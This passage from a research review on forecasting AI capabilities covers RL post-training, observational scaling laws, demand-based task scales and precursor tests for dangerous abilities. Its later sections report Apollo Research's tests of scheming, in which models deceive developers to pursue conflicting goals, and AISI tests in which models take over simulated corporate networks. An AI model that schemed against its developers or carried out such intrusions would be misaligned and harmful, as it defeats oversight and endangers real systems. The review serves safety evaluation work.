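The two sides also differ over what counts as new. Suppose a problem has ten steps and a model gets each one right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in 170,000 attempts, so 256 attempts will almost certainly all fail. If training on easier problems raises each step to 80%, the model will solve the hard problem 11% of the time. The training has only improved steps the model could already do, but for practical purposes the ability to solve the whole problem is new. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) defends a similar view, that reinforcement learning builds new abilities out of smaller tasks the model can already solve.

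Experiments on combining skills have had mixed results. *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that a model with 4 billion weights scored 69% on chains of three linked problems after training on pairs, compared with 40% after ordinary training. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that models trained on Countdown could also solve larger games and games whose solutions had an unfamiliar structure.

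In *OMEGA* (2025), however, models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed problems that needed both. *Select and Improve* (2026) suggests one reason for the difference. If a model had first seen worked examples of two-part problems, reinforcement learning extended the skill to chains of three to five parts. Without those examples, reinforcement learning gave no improvement, even though the model had all the separate skills. An earlier study had found that separate skills were enough, so it is still unclear under what conditions models learn to combine them.

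Studies of the models' internals also disagree. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identifies 13 internal features that had no detectable role in reasoning early in training but a significant one by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changed what a model tended to write but not how it represented errors in arithmetic. The two papers measured different things, so both could be right.

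Zhang and colleagues recovered 90.5% of the gain by having the base model write the answer but using the trained model's first choice of token wherever the two models' first choices differed, at about 4% of positions. The base model could evidently generate the rest of the answer once steered, but each substituted token also affected everything written after it, and the answers became almost twice as long. As in Venhoff and colleagues' experiment, the trained model still made the crucial choices.

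The evidence supports Yue and colleagues' claim that ordinary reinforcement learning mostly makes existing solutions more reliable. Later results make their stronger claim, that it cannot take a model beyond the abilities of its base model, look doubtful. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 35 billion weights and fairly short training on mathematics, so the results may not apply to the much longer training that leading developers use.

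### Revealing an ability or creating one

Enough training can teach a model things it was not close to learning, so a gain is informative only if we know how much help produced it. The single word "Alright" carries almost no information about mathematics, so any ability it brought out must have been in the model already. A full training set of worked solutions could have taught the model much of the ability. Snell and colleagues leave open whether fine-tuning reveals existing abilities or speeds up a change that further pretraining would have caused.

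Plotting the gain against the amount of training data is more useful than reporting it for one amount. A large gain from a few dozen examples suggests that the model already had most of the components, while a gain that grows steadily over thousands suggests that the training taught the capability. The smallest amounts also matter most for forecasting. On CoLA, leaving out the two smallest amounts of data raised the forecast's error from 0.064 to 0.634.

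Several comparisons help to rule out other explanations for a gain:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Many attempts before training | The model could already succeed occasionally | Yue and colleagues' base model solved 69% of problems within 256 attempts |
| Training on filler | Longer answers are enough | Llama did no better on Countdown |
| Always giving the most common answer | The model learned only which answers are frequent | This scores 2.6% on GSM8K |
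| More lenient marking | The model learned only how to present its answer | Chen and colleagues found that this raised the base model's scores |
| A second random sample of examples | The result was luck | On CommonsenseQA, forecasts from two samples had errors of 1.557 and 0.035 |

Evaluators should also know where the training examples came from. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But in each of three rounds they added about 20 worked solutions from a teacher. Although that is very little help, it means the gain did not come from reinforcement learning alone. *SkillFactory* describes how to teach reasoning habits without outside help, by rearranging the model's own answers into training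 examples.

Comparing two models on one task might take a few fine-tuning runs, but a forecast needs many more. Based on the settings Snell and colleagues list, MMLU required 78 runs and CoLA required 189, not counting the search for good training settings. Rank-1 updates would reduce the compute each run needs. Using fewer checkpoints would save more compute, but it is risky. With three checkpoints instead of nine, the error on CommonsenseQA was either 0.037 or 1.663, depending on which three the researchers chose.

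### When training brings no gain

A model that doesn't improve may be far from the ability, but the training may also have given it nothing to learn from. In a common form of reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and training adjusts it according to how each attempt compares with the group's average. As Cai and colleagues explain, the advantage given to attempt *i* is

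(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*) / (*σ* + *ε*)

where *r*ᵢ is its reward, *r̄* is the average reward, *σ* is the spread of rewards and *ε* is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and all the advantages are zero. The problem then has no effect on the model. A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of a success in a group of eight, so it could go through a great deal of training without learning from a problem it can sometimes solve. Chen and colleagues could train on such problems only because their version penalises wrong answers even when all the attempts are wrong.

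In the Countdown experiment, Llama appeared to have much less potential than Qwen when both were trained with reinforcement learning alone. Training Llama on 1,000 examples, including ones with wrong answers, closed the gap. An evaluator who saw only the first result would have mistaken one missing set of habits for a general lack of ability.

If brief training doesn't improve a model, that shows only that the kind of training, data and budget the evaluator tried didn't work. The failure is more informative if the same procedure works on another model known to be close to the ability, and if fine-tuning on worked solutions and reinforcement learning both fail. Baherwani and colleagues found that the point at which a model gains an ability also varies with the random seed, so a failure in one model is weaker evidence about the next one trained in the same way.

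When brief training fails to improve a model's score, the result is hardest to interpret on long tasks that combine many skills. Snell and colleagues warn that fine-tuning may work less well for AI agents, which have to use many skills together. A few hundred examples might teach a model one missing skill, but a model that lacks three could learn two of them and still score no higher on the whole task.

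## Can scores on other tests predict an ability still out of reach?

Ordinary benchmark scores can sometimes predict how well strong models will do on tasks that weaker models can barely do. One set of such forecasts, published in advance, held up on 20 later models. Unlike brief training, this approach needs only test scores, so it works even on models whose weights are secret. But it works only if some models already show a little of the ability, and it can't take account of anything on which all the tested models score alike.

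### Many scores, few dimensions

A scaling law is a formula for how performance changes with a model's size or training compute. Researchers usually fit one to three to five models from a single family, because some families get more ability out of the same compute than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, found a way to use many families at once. They assumed that a few underlying abilities determine a model's scores on all benchmarks, and worked in four steps:

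1. Put the scores in a table, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They used 77 base models from 21 families, and benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills.
2. Summarise the columns with principal component analysis. This standard statistical method finds the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models, then the one that captures the most of what remains, and so on. The first of these components accounted for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three for about 97%.
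3. Relate the target ability to the three components *S*₁, *S*₂ and *S*₃ with the formula score = *σ*(*β*₁*S*₁ + *β*₂*S*₂ + *β*₃*S*₃ + *α*). The *β*s and *α* are constants fitted to the data, and *σ*(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1.
4. Fit the formula to weaker models only, then check its predictions on stronger ones.

The first component is roughly an average of all the scores. The other two mainly reflect mathematics and programming.

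The S-curve lets evaluators extrapolate from very low scores. Suppose three weak models score 1.8%, 4.7% and 11.9% on the target task, and their sums inside the brackets are −4, −3 and −2. The formula then predicts a score of 50% for a model whose sum is 0 and 88% for one whose sum is 2. But if the weak models all score exactly zero, almost any curve that rises later would fit them equally well. An evaluator would first need to find some sign of success, perhaps by sampling thousands of answers, as Hu and colleagues did with PassUntil.

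A model that doesn't exist yet has no benchmark scores, so forecasting its abilities takes one more step. Ruan and colleagues found that within a model family, the first component rises almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute. A developer can therefore estimate a larger model's components from its planned compute.

### How well the predictions worked

Ruan and colleagues tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had labelled emergent: subtraction, multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the two language tasks, they fitted the formula to 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, and predicted the scores of 30 stronger models. Many of the 47 could already do the arithmetic, so for those tasks the researchers lowered the compute limit to a quarter of that level and left school mathematics out of the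 benchmarks. The predictions were much more accurate than ones based on compute alone.

They also predicted how well models would work as agents, which act over many rounds instead of answering once. They held out the top tenth of models on each of two agent benchmarks, and the formula accurately predicted the held-out scores from models that scored more than 10 points lower. The formula gave programming ability a large weight on both benchmarks. But they tested only three predictions, for GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and GPT-4 on the other.

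The best evidence comes from forecasts published in May 2024, before the models they were tested on existed. Four months later, the forecasts for the emergent tasks were still accurate on 20 new models, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. This makes it unlikely that the method was just tuned to fit old results.

The method also doesn't require testing many models. Ruan and colleagues used 12 well-chosen models instead of 47 and got similar predictions of how much chain-of-thought prompting would help stronger models at mathematics.

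These results don't give a false-alarm rate, because Ruan and colleagues and Snell and colleagues both chose tasks on which larger models were already known to do better.

### Forecasting agents by date

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to predict how well the best agents would perform on a given date. They extrapolated a general measure of ability to that date with a straight line, then used an S-curve to convert it into a benchmark score. For the general measure, they tried the first principal component and Elo, a rating based on which of two models' answers people prefer.

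They tested six versions on 38 existing models by fitting each version to earlier models and predicting the best later ones. These are the typical errors, in percentage points:

| General measure | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Pimpale and colleagues used release dates and Elo for their forecasts because both are public for nearly all leading models. Some test periods lasted only two months, so the forecast errors are weak evidence of accuracy a year ahead.

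They made a cautious forecast for a simple agent and a higher one for agents that developers had carefully optimised:

| Benchmark | Simple agent, January 2026 | Optimised agent, January 2026 | Optimised agent reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54% | 87% | March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking problems) | 55% | 66% | December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |

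The ranges in brackets are meant to contain the true value with 95% certainty. For RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, the range for matching human experts ran from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be much use for planning.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. In the company's own tests, the model scored 80.9% on SWE-bench Verified, 6 points below the higher forecast and 27 above the lower one. One score is a weak test of the method. A model may also have seen a public benchmark's problems during training, which would raise its score without making it more able.

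The gap between the two forecasts also shows how much elicitation matters. With Pimpale and colleagues' simple agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the SWE-bench problems, but the best public agent built on the same model solved 62%. This difference is about three times their forecasting method's typical error. Forecasters therefore have to say how much effort they expect people to put into the agent.

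### Rating tasks by what they demand

Principal components depend on which models and benchmarks go into the table. Of two earlier studies of language models, done a few months apart, one found three underlying factors and the other found only one. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, avoid this problem by rating the tasks first. Their system, ADeLe, uses 18 scales. Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how much work it involves.

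Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. GPT-4o used written descriptions of each level to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters, who all helped write the paper.

The levels are meant to be comparable across scales. As a rule of thumb, about one person in 1,000 should be able to answer a question at level 4, and one in 10,000 at level 5. This is doubtful for at least the Sally–Anne test, in which a child has to realise that Sally will look for her marble where she left it. The paper suggests level 4 in social understanding for this test, but most children pass it by about the age of five.

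Zhou and colleagues measure each of a model's abilities using only the questions that demand that ability at least as much as any other. They calculate the share the model gets right at each level of demand and fit a falling S-curve. The ability score is roughly the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights scored 4.3 for knowledge of natural science, based on 3,785 questions that it answered with 62% accuracy. Adding many more level 5 questions would lower its accuracy to below 40%, but the ability score would stay at 4.3.

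Comparing the two kinds of rating can explain results that look contradictory. One model with 14 billion weights scored 90.5% on GSM8K and 13.3% on the hard version of OlymMATH, though both are supposed to test mathematical reasoning. Its reasoning abilities were rated between 4.2 and 4.5. GSM8K questions typically demand levels 0 to 2, while the hard OlymMATH questions demand about 4 and sometimes 5.

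### A small example

Suppose a task demands level 4 in reasoning and level 4 in knowledge, and a model needs both to succeed. If its ability is *a* and the demand is *d*, let its chance of meeting that demand be *σ*(2(*a* − *d*)), which is 50% when the two are equal. If the two chances are independent, the chance of success is their product:

| Model | Reasoning | Knowledge | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
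| Current model | 4 | 2 | 50% × 1.8% = 0.9% |
| Successor with better reasoning | 6 | 2 | 98% × 1.8% = 1.8% |
| Successor with more knowledge | 4 | 4 | 50% × 50% = 25% |

Both successors gain two levels, so their average ability is the same, but only one of them comes close to doing the task. A single-number capability index would not show this difference.

The example also points to a weakness in the formula Ruan and colleagues used. The formula adds the components together, so enough strength in one can make up for a lack of another. That is reasonable for some tasks, but not for one that a model can't do at all without a particular skill.

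### Predicting success on unfamiliar tasks

For each of 15 language models, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model, or predictor, to estimate the chance that the language model would answer a new question correctly. Each predictor learns from the demand ratings of earlier questions and whether the language model got them right. They measured how often the predictor gives a higher chance to a question the language model gets right than to one it gets wrong. Guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect predictor would score 1.

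| Questions to predict | Average score | Average error in the stated chances |
|---|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 | 1 point |
| Tasks left out of the training data | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Whole benchmarks left out of the training data | 0.75 | 4 points |

On familiar tasks, a fine-tuned language model that read the full text of each question did about as well as the demand-based predictor. On new tasks its score fell to 0.79, and on new benchmarks it lost much more accuracy than the demand-based predictor did. The demand ratings seem to capture something that carries over from one test to another.

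*ADeLe*, Microsoft's summary of the work, gives an accuracy of about 88% on new tasks. This seems to be a misreading of the paper, where the closest figure is GPT-4o's score of 0.88 on familiar tasks.

These predictions cover what an existing model can do on an unfamiliar task. To forecast how a future model will perform, an evaluator would also have to predict how its abilities will grow. The scales are weakest at the top, the range that matters most for such forecasts, because the battery has few good questions at level 5 or above and the best models still answer many of those correctly. Ability scores above 5 are therefore extrapolations.

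### How often trends hold

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often benchmark scores follow a simple trend as pretraining loss falls. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped suddenly, were very noisy or showed no trend.

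Small choices could also change the result. For one reading task, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve sooner than those trained on another, but the order reversed when Lourie and colleagues measured loss on computer code instead of web text. They also compared ten tasks that two research teams had both used and found clearly different trends on three. On CommonsenseQA, one team's scores followed a clean trend while the other's rose and fell, though the teams had used different numbers of answer options.

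Lourie and colleagues got the 39% figure by predicting scores from loss rather than from other benchmarks, and they counted a sudden jump as irregular, though an S-curve can often fit one. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often Ruan and colleagues' method succeeds. It does show that an evaluator can't assume a trend exists just because other tasks have one. Studies that report successful forecasts may have chosen tasks whose scores happen to follow a regular trend.

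Du and colleagues found that models of different sizes scored similarly when they had the same loss, but according to *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), this depends on keeping the training data the same. Developers often change the data from one generation of models to the next, so a trend fitted to old models may not apply to new ones.

### What the scores leave out

Principal component analysis uses differences between models' scores. If every model scores zero on a skill, that skill contributes nothing to the components, so fitting can't show how much it matters for the target ability. The same is true of a skill that no benchmark requires, because the data contain no scores for it.

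In the example above, suppose the task also demands level 4 in long-term planning, and that every existing model is at level 1. The same formula gives about a 0.2% chance of meeting this demand. The successor with more knowledge would then succeed about once in 1,600 attempts instead of once in four. If a new training method later raised planning to level 4, success would jump to 12.5% with no change in reasoning or knowledge. An evaluator who knew only about reasoning and knowledge would first expect success too early. After correcting the forecast to fit the failures, the evaluator would then be surprised by the jump.

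Something like this seems to have happened with reasoning. Zhou and colleagues say their reasoning scales may not have separated models very well before 2025, when models trained to reason at length became common. They keep scales that don't yet distinguish models, because a scale chosen only for its usefulness on current models would miss such a change. Keeping them helps only with abilities someone has thought of. The first version of ADeLe, for instance, has no scale for navigation and doesn't cover images or robotics.

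The forecasts also miss enabling changes, because two models with identical scores get identical forecasts.

#### Looking for a missing dimension

Large prediction errors can help evaluators find abilities they haven't measured. If several models fail tasks they were predicted to pass, the tasks probably require such an ability. Unexpected successes may mean that a new model has gained an ability its predecessors lacked.

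Clustered failures are a more specific clue. Suppose four models each have a predicted 90% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly. If their failures were independent, all four would fail the same question only once in 10,000, so an evaluator would expect no such questions. If all four fail the same 20, those questions probably have something in common. Zhou and colleagues cite work by Siska and others, who found that models' results on the questions in a benchmark were correlated, partly because the models failed at the same points.

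The shared cause may just be a wrong answer key, so someone has to read the questions. Automatic filters can make this harder by removing questions that are needed as evidence. Zhou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to find questions with wrong reference answers, and a human reviewer checked 50 of the worst-rated ones. The reviewer agreed that the reference answer was wrong for 32% of them, disagreed for 6% and was unsure about the rest. Some of the questions the reviewer was unsure about may have been sound but unusually hard.

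If every model fails a task, an evaluator may be able to tell them apart with easier versions, or with harder ones if every model passes. Zhou and colleagues note that psychologists can miss an ability altogether when a test covers too narrow a range of difficulty. Testing people or specialised AI systems on the same questions could also help, because they may differ on a skill that all general-purpose models lack.

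None of these checks can find a requirement of the target ability that no test covers, because no model gets the chance to fail at it. To find one, an evaluator has to list what the ability requires and write tests for the parts that nobody has measured, as the designers of purpose-built precursor tests try to do.

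## Have precursor tests given warning of dangerous abilities?

Precursor tests have sometimes given warning of dangerous abilities, but not reliably. Apollo Research's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) reports that Apollo's precursor tests for deceptive behaviour poorly predicted the results of its later, more direct tests. On one simulated company network, the number of steps AI models completed rose for about eighteen months before a model took over the whole network. On a harder network, two models succeeded the first time anyone tested them, so evaluators had no record of earlier progress.

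### Why developers want an early signal

Safeguards take time to build. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability only in a finished model, it has to delay the release or go ahead with weak protection. A warning is therefore most useful when it comes early enough for the developer to build the safeguards before the model is finished.

OpenAI strengthened its safeguards for Astra, a model with strong hacking abilities. It extended its monitoring of high-risk users and trained the model to resist attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help. In the company's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of such requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

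Several leading developers have written policies for deciding when they need such measures. As Pistillo explains in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’* (2025), a company names in advance the levels of ability at which it would be too dangerous to continue without more protection. The company promises to add safeguards if a model reaches one of these thresholds, or to stop if those safeguards are not good enough. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies committed to producing such policies.

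OpenAI's policy has a High and a Critical threshold for hacking. Under this policy, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal.

In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, a report on the model's abilities and risks, placed GPT-5.6 Sol at High. In August, OpenAI announced that the unreleased model Astra had done well enough on early tests that the company could not rule out Critical. Acting at that point, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed the threshold, builds in a safety margin. A wider margin means fewer misses but more false alarms.

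This alarm seems to have been correct, since the UK government's AI Security Institute later found evidence that Astra met the Critical threshold. The alarm gave OpenAI some time before the release, but it came from testing the model that had the ability, not from a precursor in an earlier model. A developer needs a different kind of test to learn that an ability is coming before any model has it.

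### Splitting a dangerous ability into parts

Pistillo and Stix (2024), in *Pre-Deployment Information Sharing*, propose breaking each dangerous ability into precursory capabilities and testing for those. They place each precursor on a spectrum by how close it is to the full ability, which they call a red line, and divide the spectrum into zones. For instance, a skill that many harmless jobs also require might fall in a zone far from the red line, while one that covers most of the dangerous task might fall in a zone near it.

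The zones determine who should receive what information. Developers would report a precursor as soon as they found it in internal tests, before releasing the model. Government AI safety institutes would receive these reports and exchange them with institutes in other countries. As precursors came closer to a red line, the institutes would protect the information more strictly, and could classify it if necessary.

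Pistillo's 2025 paper goes further and recommends that precursors replace the thresholds in company policies, partly because the existing thresholds were vague. OpenAI's policy referred to "meaningfully improved" help with weapons, which reasonable people could interpret differently, and Anthropic had not yet defined its highest thresholds. Policies also varied too much for outsiders to compare them easily. Pistillo wants standards bodies to draw up a common list of precursors, starting from a preliminary agreement among the companies.

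Narrow, well-defined skills are easier to test than a broad level of danger, and a common list of them would make companies' results comparable. However, a list can include only dangers that somebody has thought of. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's 2023 policy did not cover scheming (an AI model working against its developers or users to pursue a conflicting goal), which tests of later models revealed.

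The zones also don't measure time. A model might gain a distant precursor and the full ability in the same round of training, or gain a near one and then make no progress for years. To tell which early reports were likely to be false alarms, an institute that received them would need to know how often, and how soon, the dangerous ability follows each precursor.

### Apollo Research's test of its own tests

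Apollo Research, where Pistillo wrote the 2025 paper, published a check on its own precursor tests in July 2025. Apollo had designed these tests in May 2024 to measure two abilities it considered necessary for scheming. One was reasoning about oneself, such as noticing that something in the surroundings is affecting one's own work. The other was keeping track of what another person knows and acting accordingly. Apollo used the results in its assessment of GPT-4o.

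In December 2024, Apollo published tests of scheming itself. A model received a goal, then encountered information showing that the goal conflicted with what its developers or users wanted. Apollo recorded whether the model used deception or other subversive behaviour to pursue the goal. Because Apollo had chosen the precursors seven months before releasing these tests, this is a fairer trial of whether the precursors predict scheming than if it had picked them afterwards.

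Each test had an easy, a medium and a hard version, with more hints in the easier ones. Apollo ran every test 100 times on each of 22 models and recorded how often the model succeeded. With 100 runs, the chance error in a single success rate is at most about 10 percentage points either way. But 22 models is a small sample for judging how well one set of scores predicts another.

#### Correlation with general ability

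Apollo first compared both sets of scores with a public index of models' general ability. The correlation was 0.816 for the precursor tests and a statistically insignificant 0.412 for the scheming tests. Squaring these correlations gives the share of the variation in scores associated with general ability, about 67% for the precursor tests and 17% for the scheming tests.

The precursor tests may therefore have measured mostly how capable a model was overall. They could still be useful, because general ability can help predict a specific one, as Ruan and colleagues found. But an evaluator should check whether a precursor test predicts the target ability better than an index of general ability does, because otherwise the extra test adds nothing to the forecast.

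#### Looking for a threshold that works

An alarm based on precursor tests needs one threshold for the precursor score that triggers it and another for the scheming score at which evaluators consider the dangerous ability present. A miss is a model that reaches the scheming threshold without triggering the alarm. Apollo wanted to be able to claim, for example, that no model averaging 0.3 on the precursor tests scores above 0.1 on scheming.

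It tried 100 pairs of thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs produced few misses, but often because the scheming threshold was so high that there was little to miss, as in the pair with a precursor threshold of 0.32 and a scheming threshold of 0.85. Many of the more useful pairs, in which the precursor threshold was at least as high as the scheming threshold, did produce misses.

Apollo Research judged these error rates "unacceptably bad for high-risk cases". It considered false alarms less important than misses, which is sensible for a single dangerous ability. But a policy that requires costly action after every alarm also needs a low false-alarm rate, especially if the ability is rare.

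Apollo then fitted a straight line to predict the scheming scores from the precursor scores, but it explained little of the variation. The easy precursor tests best predicted results on scheming tests of the same difficulty. Even this overstates the tests' predictive value, because nobody in May 2024 could have known which versions would be most useful.

#### Why the hard versions misled

Apollo expected models to score higher on the precursor tests than on the scheming tests, because a component should usually be easier than the whole ability. Models mostly did so on the easy and medium versions but not on the hard ones.

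The hard precursor tests often depended on a single unexpected insight. In one, the model had to realise without any hint that something was changing its output. This almost never happens in normal use, so even very capable models often didn't check for it and scored zero. They may have been able to deal with the problem once they knew about it. If so, they had an ability that their scores didn't reflect, and an evaluator would have been wrong to find those scores reassuring.

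This was partly visible in the scores before anyone compared them with scheming. Models did better on the easy precursor test than on the medium one in 75.9% of cases and worse in 8.3%. Ties were much more common between the medium and hard tests because many models scored zero. A test can't predict which of the models that score zero on it will show the target ability first.

Apollo describes the work as a small piece of evidence, less rigorous than a full paper, and says both sets of tests could be much better. It compared finished models rather than following any model through training, so it did not measure lead time. Still, its precursors would have given poor warning, even though they seemed plausible enough to use in assessing a real model.

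### Testing the target directly

Apollo advises evaluators to try to build a direct test of the target ability before settling for a precursor test. A direct test spares them from guessing which component abilities matter, and it also covers whether a model can combine them. But Apollo's own scheming tests illustrate how difficult direct tests can be to build.

Scores on the scheming tests depended on both ability and inclination. A model that could scheme but was not inclined to would have scored low, and no test of its abilities alone could have predicted that. The weak prediction may therefore be partly due to the scheming tests. The lower correlation with general ability fits this explanation, since a more capable model is not necessarily more willing to scheme.

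It could also help explain why the easy versions gave the best predictions. The easy scheming tests more explicitly encouraged models to consider and act on a conflict with their developers, which may have reduced differences in inclination. Apollo did not test this. It thinks that ability and inclination are becoming harder to separate in scheming, but that the distinction still makes sense for abilities such as AI research or sabotage.

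Apollo accepts that evaluators can't yet measure some targets directly. A direct test also gives no warning while every model scores zero, and by the first success the ability has already begun to emerge. The advice to test directly is therefore better suited to checking whether a model is dangerous now than to forecasting when a later one will be. To forecast that, evaluators need either a graded version of the direct test or a precursor with a better record than Apollo's.

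### Precursors of long autonomous work

Many dangerous tasks would require a model to work alone for a long time. Realistic tests of this are expensive to build and run, and they use so many skills at once that a score doesn't show which skill is missing. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, a 2025 workshop paper by Brown, Du Toit and colleagues, looks for simpler skills that such work depends on. It proposes three, which it calls persistence, dexterity and adaptability, and introduces programs that generate simple tests of each.

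The researchers compared models' scores on these tests with their scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. A test of adaptability based on developmental psychology correlated at 0.95 with SWE-bench, and three others correlated above 0.8. One test that takes only about ten steps correlated strongly with many others that take hundreds. A test that short would take little enough compute to run on every checkpoint.

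Brown and colleagues used the scores to predict how well models would do on SWE-bench. The predictions were correct, but their uncertainty ranges were wide, so this was not very difficult. The 0.95 correlation is also the highest of several, and the highest of many correlations tends to be lower in a new trial.

A high correlation doesn't show that adaptability is a precursor of long autonomous work, because more capable models tend to do better on most tests. Apollo's tests had a correlation of 0.816 with general ability but predicted scheming poorly. Models could also already solve many SWE-bench problems, so the experiment did not forecast an ability that models didn't yet have. A stronger trial would record predictions in advance for a task that every current model fails.

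### Counting steps through a simulated network

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has tests that measure a target ability directly and still give credit for partial success. The 32-step network described at the start of this report, which AISI calls The Last Ones, is one of them. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to take it over. The budget in the table is the number of tokens a model could use in each attempt:

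| Model | Budget | Average steps completed | Complete takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | Smaller | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Smaller | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million tokens | 16 | None in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million tokens | 22 | 3 in 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 100 million tokens | – | 6 in 10 |

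Step counts had risen almost sixfold on the same budget before the first takeover, and Opus 4.6's average of 16 could have suggested that success was near. If all the steps were equally hard and an attempt ended at the first failure, a model with that average would finish about one attempt in five. Opus 4.6 failed ten times in a row, which would happen only about 9% of the time for such a model. By the same reasoning, Mythos Preview should have finished nearly half its attempts, but it finished three in ten. These samples are too small to rule out bad luck. The results would also be expected if the later steps were harder, in which case a forecast that treated every step alike would have predicted a takeover too early.

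The token budget also affected the results. Opus 4.6 got six steps further on average with more tokens, and AISI expected Mythos Preview to keep improving beyond 100 million tokens. An evaluator who tested only on a small budget would have underestimated how close the models were to completing the task.

#### A trend that was too slow

AISI also has narrower hacking tasks that test specific skills. No model could complete the expert-level tasks before April 2025, a year before the first takeover of the network. Nobody could have known that the gap would be a year, because there was no earlier takeover to learn from.

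AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* uses these tasks to estimate the longest task that a model can complete 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. At that rate, the length would grow almost sixfold in a year, rather than almost threefold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted.

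The narrow tasks therefore gave a correct warning that hacking ability was increasing at an accelerating rate, but a forecast based on them would still have been too low. By then, the tasks had also become too easy to measure the best models. Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest ones every time, even though AISI limited it to 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says that without this limit, success rates are so high that it can't calculate a task length.

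#### A failure in the wrong place

AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, was meant to test attacks on operational technology, the computer systems that control industrial equipment. The first version of Mythos Preview did not complete it, but it got stuck in the section with ordinary office computers, so its failure was not evidence about whether it could attack the industrial systems. A later checkpoint of the same model completed the network in 3 of 10 attempts.

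AISI reported the failure in April and the success in May, with no new model release in between. A policy that requires only one round of testing per model could miss a change like this.

### The same skills but less progress

Tests of separate skills can make two models look equally close to an ability when one is further behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, compares models whose weights anyone can download with earlier ones that developers keep private. The downloadable model GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, but on the 32-step network it got only about as far as the older Opus 4.5. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5 on the narrow tasks but fell behind the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on the network.

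In both cases, the narrow tasks made the model look closer to taking over a network than it was. AISI treats this comparison as weaker evidence than the narrow tasks because it uses only a few networks.

The number of steps a model completes doesn't show why it stopped. GLM-5.2 progressed much like Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI notes that the model might have lacked the hacking skill for a particular step, or the ability to keep planning and working for so long. The difference matters for forecasting because a developer could improve a model's general ability to do long tasks without teaching it anything about hacking. Starting some attempts just past the point where the model stalled would help distinguish the two explanations, because a model that lacks only one skill should then make progress again.

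*CyScenarioBench*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, also describes models that do well on individual tasks but fail when they have to combine them or recover from their own mistakes. Irregular concludes that tests of single tasks underestimate the risk. These tests seem more likely to overestimate it for a model that can't yet combine its skills, because its scores make it look more capable than it is. They underestimate the risk later, when a model learns to combine its skills but its scores on single tasks hardly change.

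### A harder network that gave no warning

AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a harder network with stronger security than The Last Ones, and did not deliberately leave a way in. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), GPT-6 Astra took over the network in all 11 of its completed attempts and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. GPT-5.6 Sol had come out only in July, and AISI published the results on 1 December.

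In *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, Constantin (2026) quotes AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, as saying that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". AISI had not used the network before, so it had no earlier scores from which to estimate a trend. The Last Ones had a planted route that could be divided into steps beforehand, which was the easiest way to measure partial progress. The new test had no planted route, which made it more realistic but meant that partial progress could not be measured this way.

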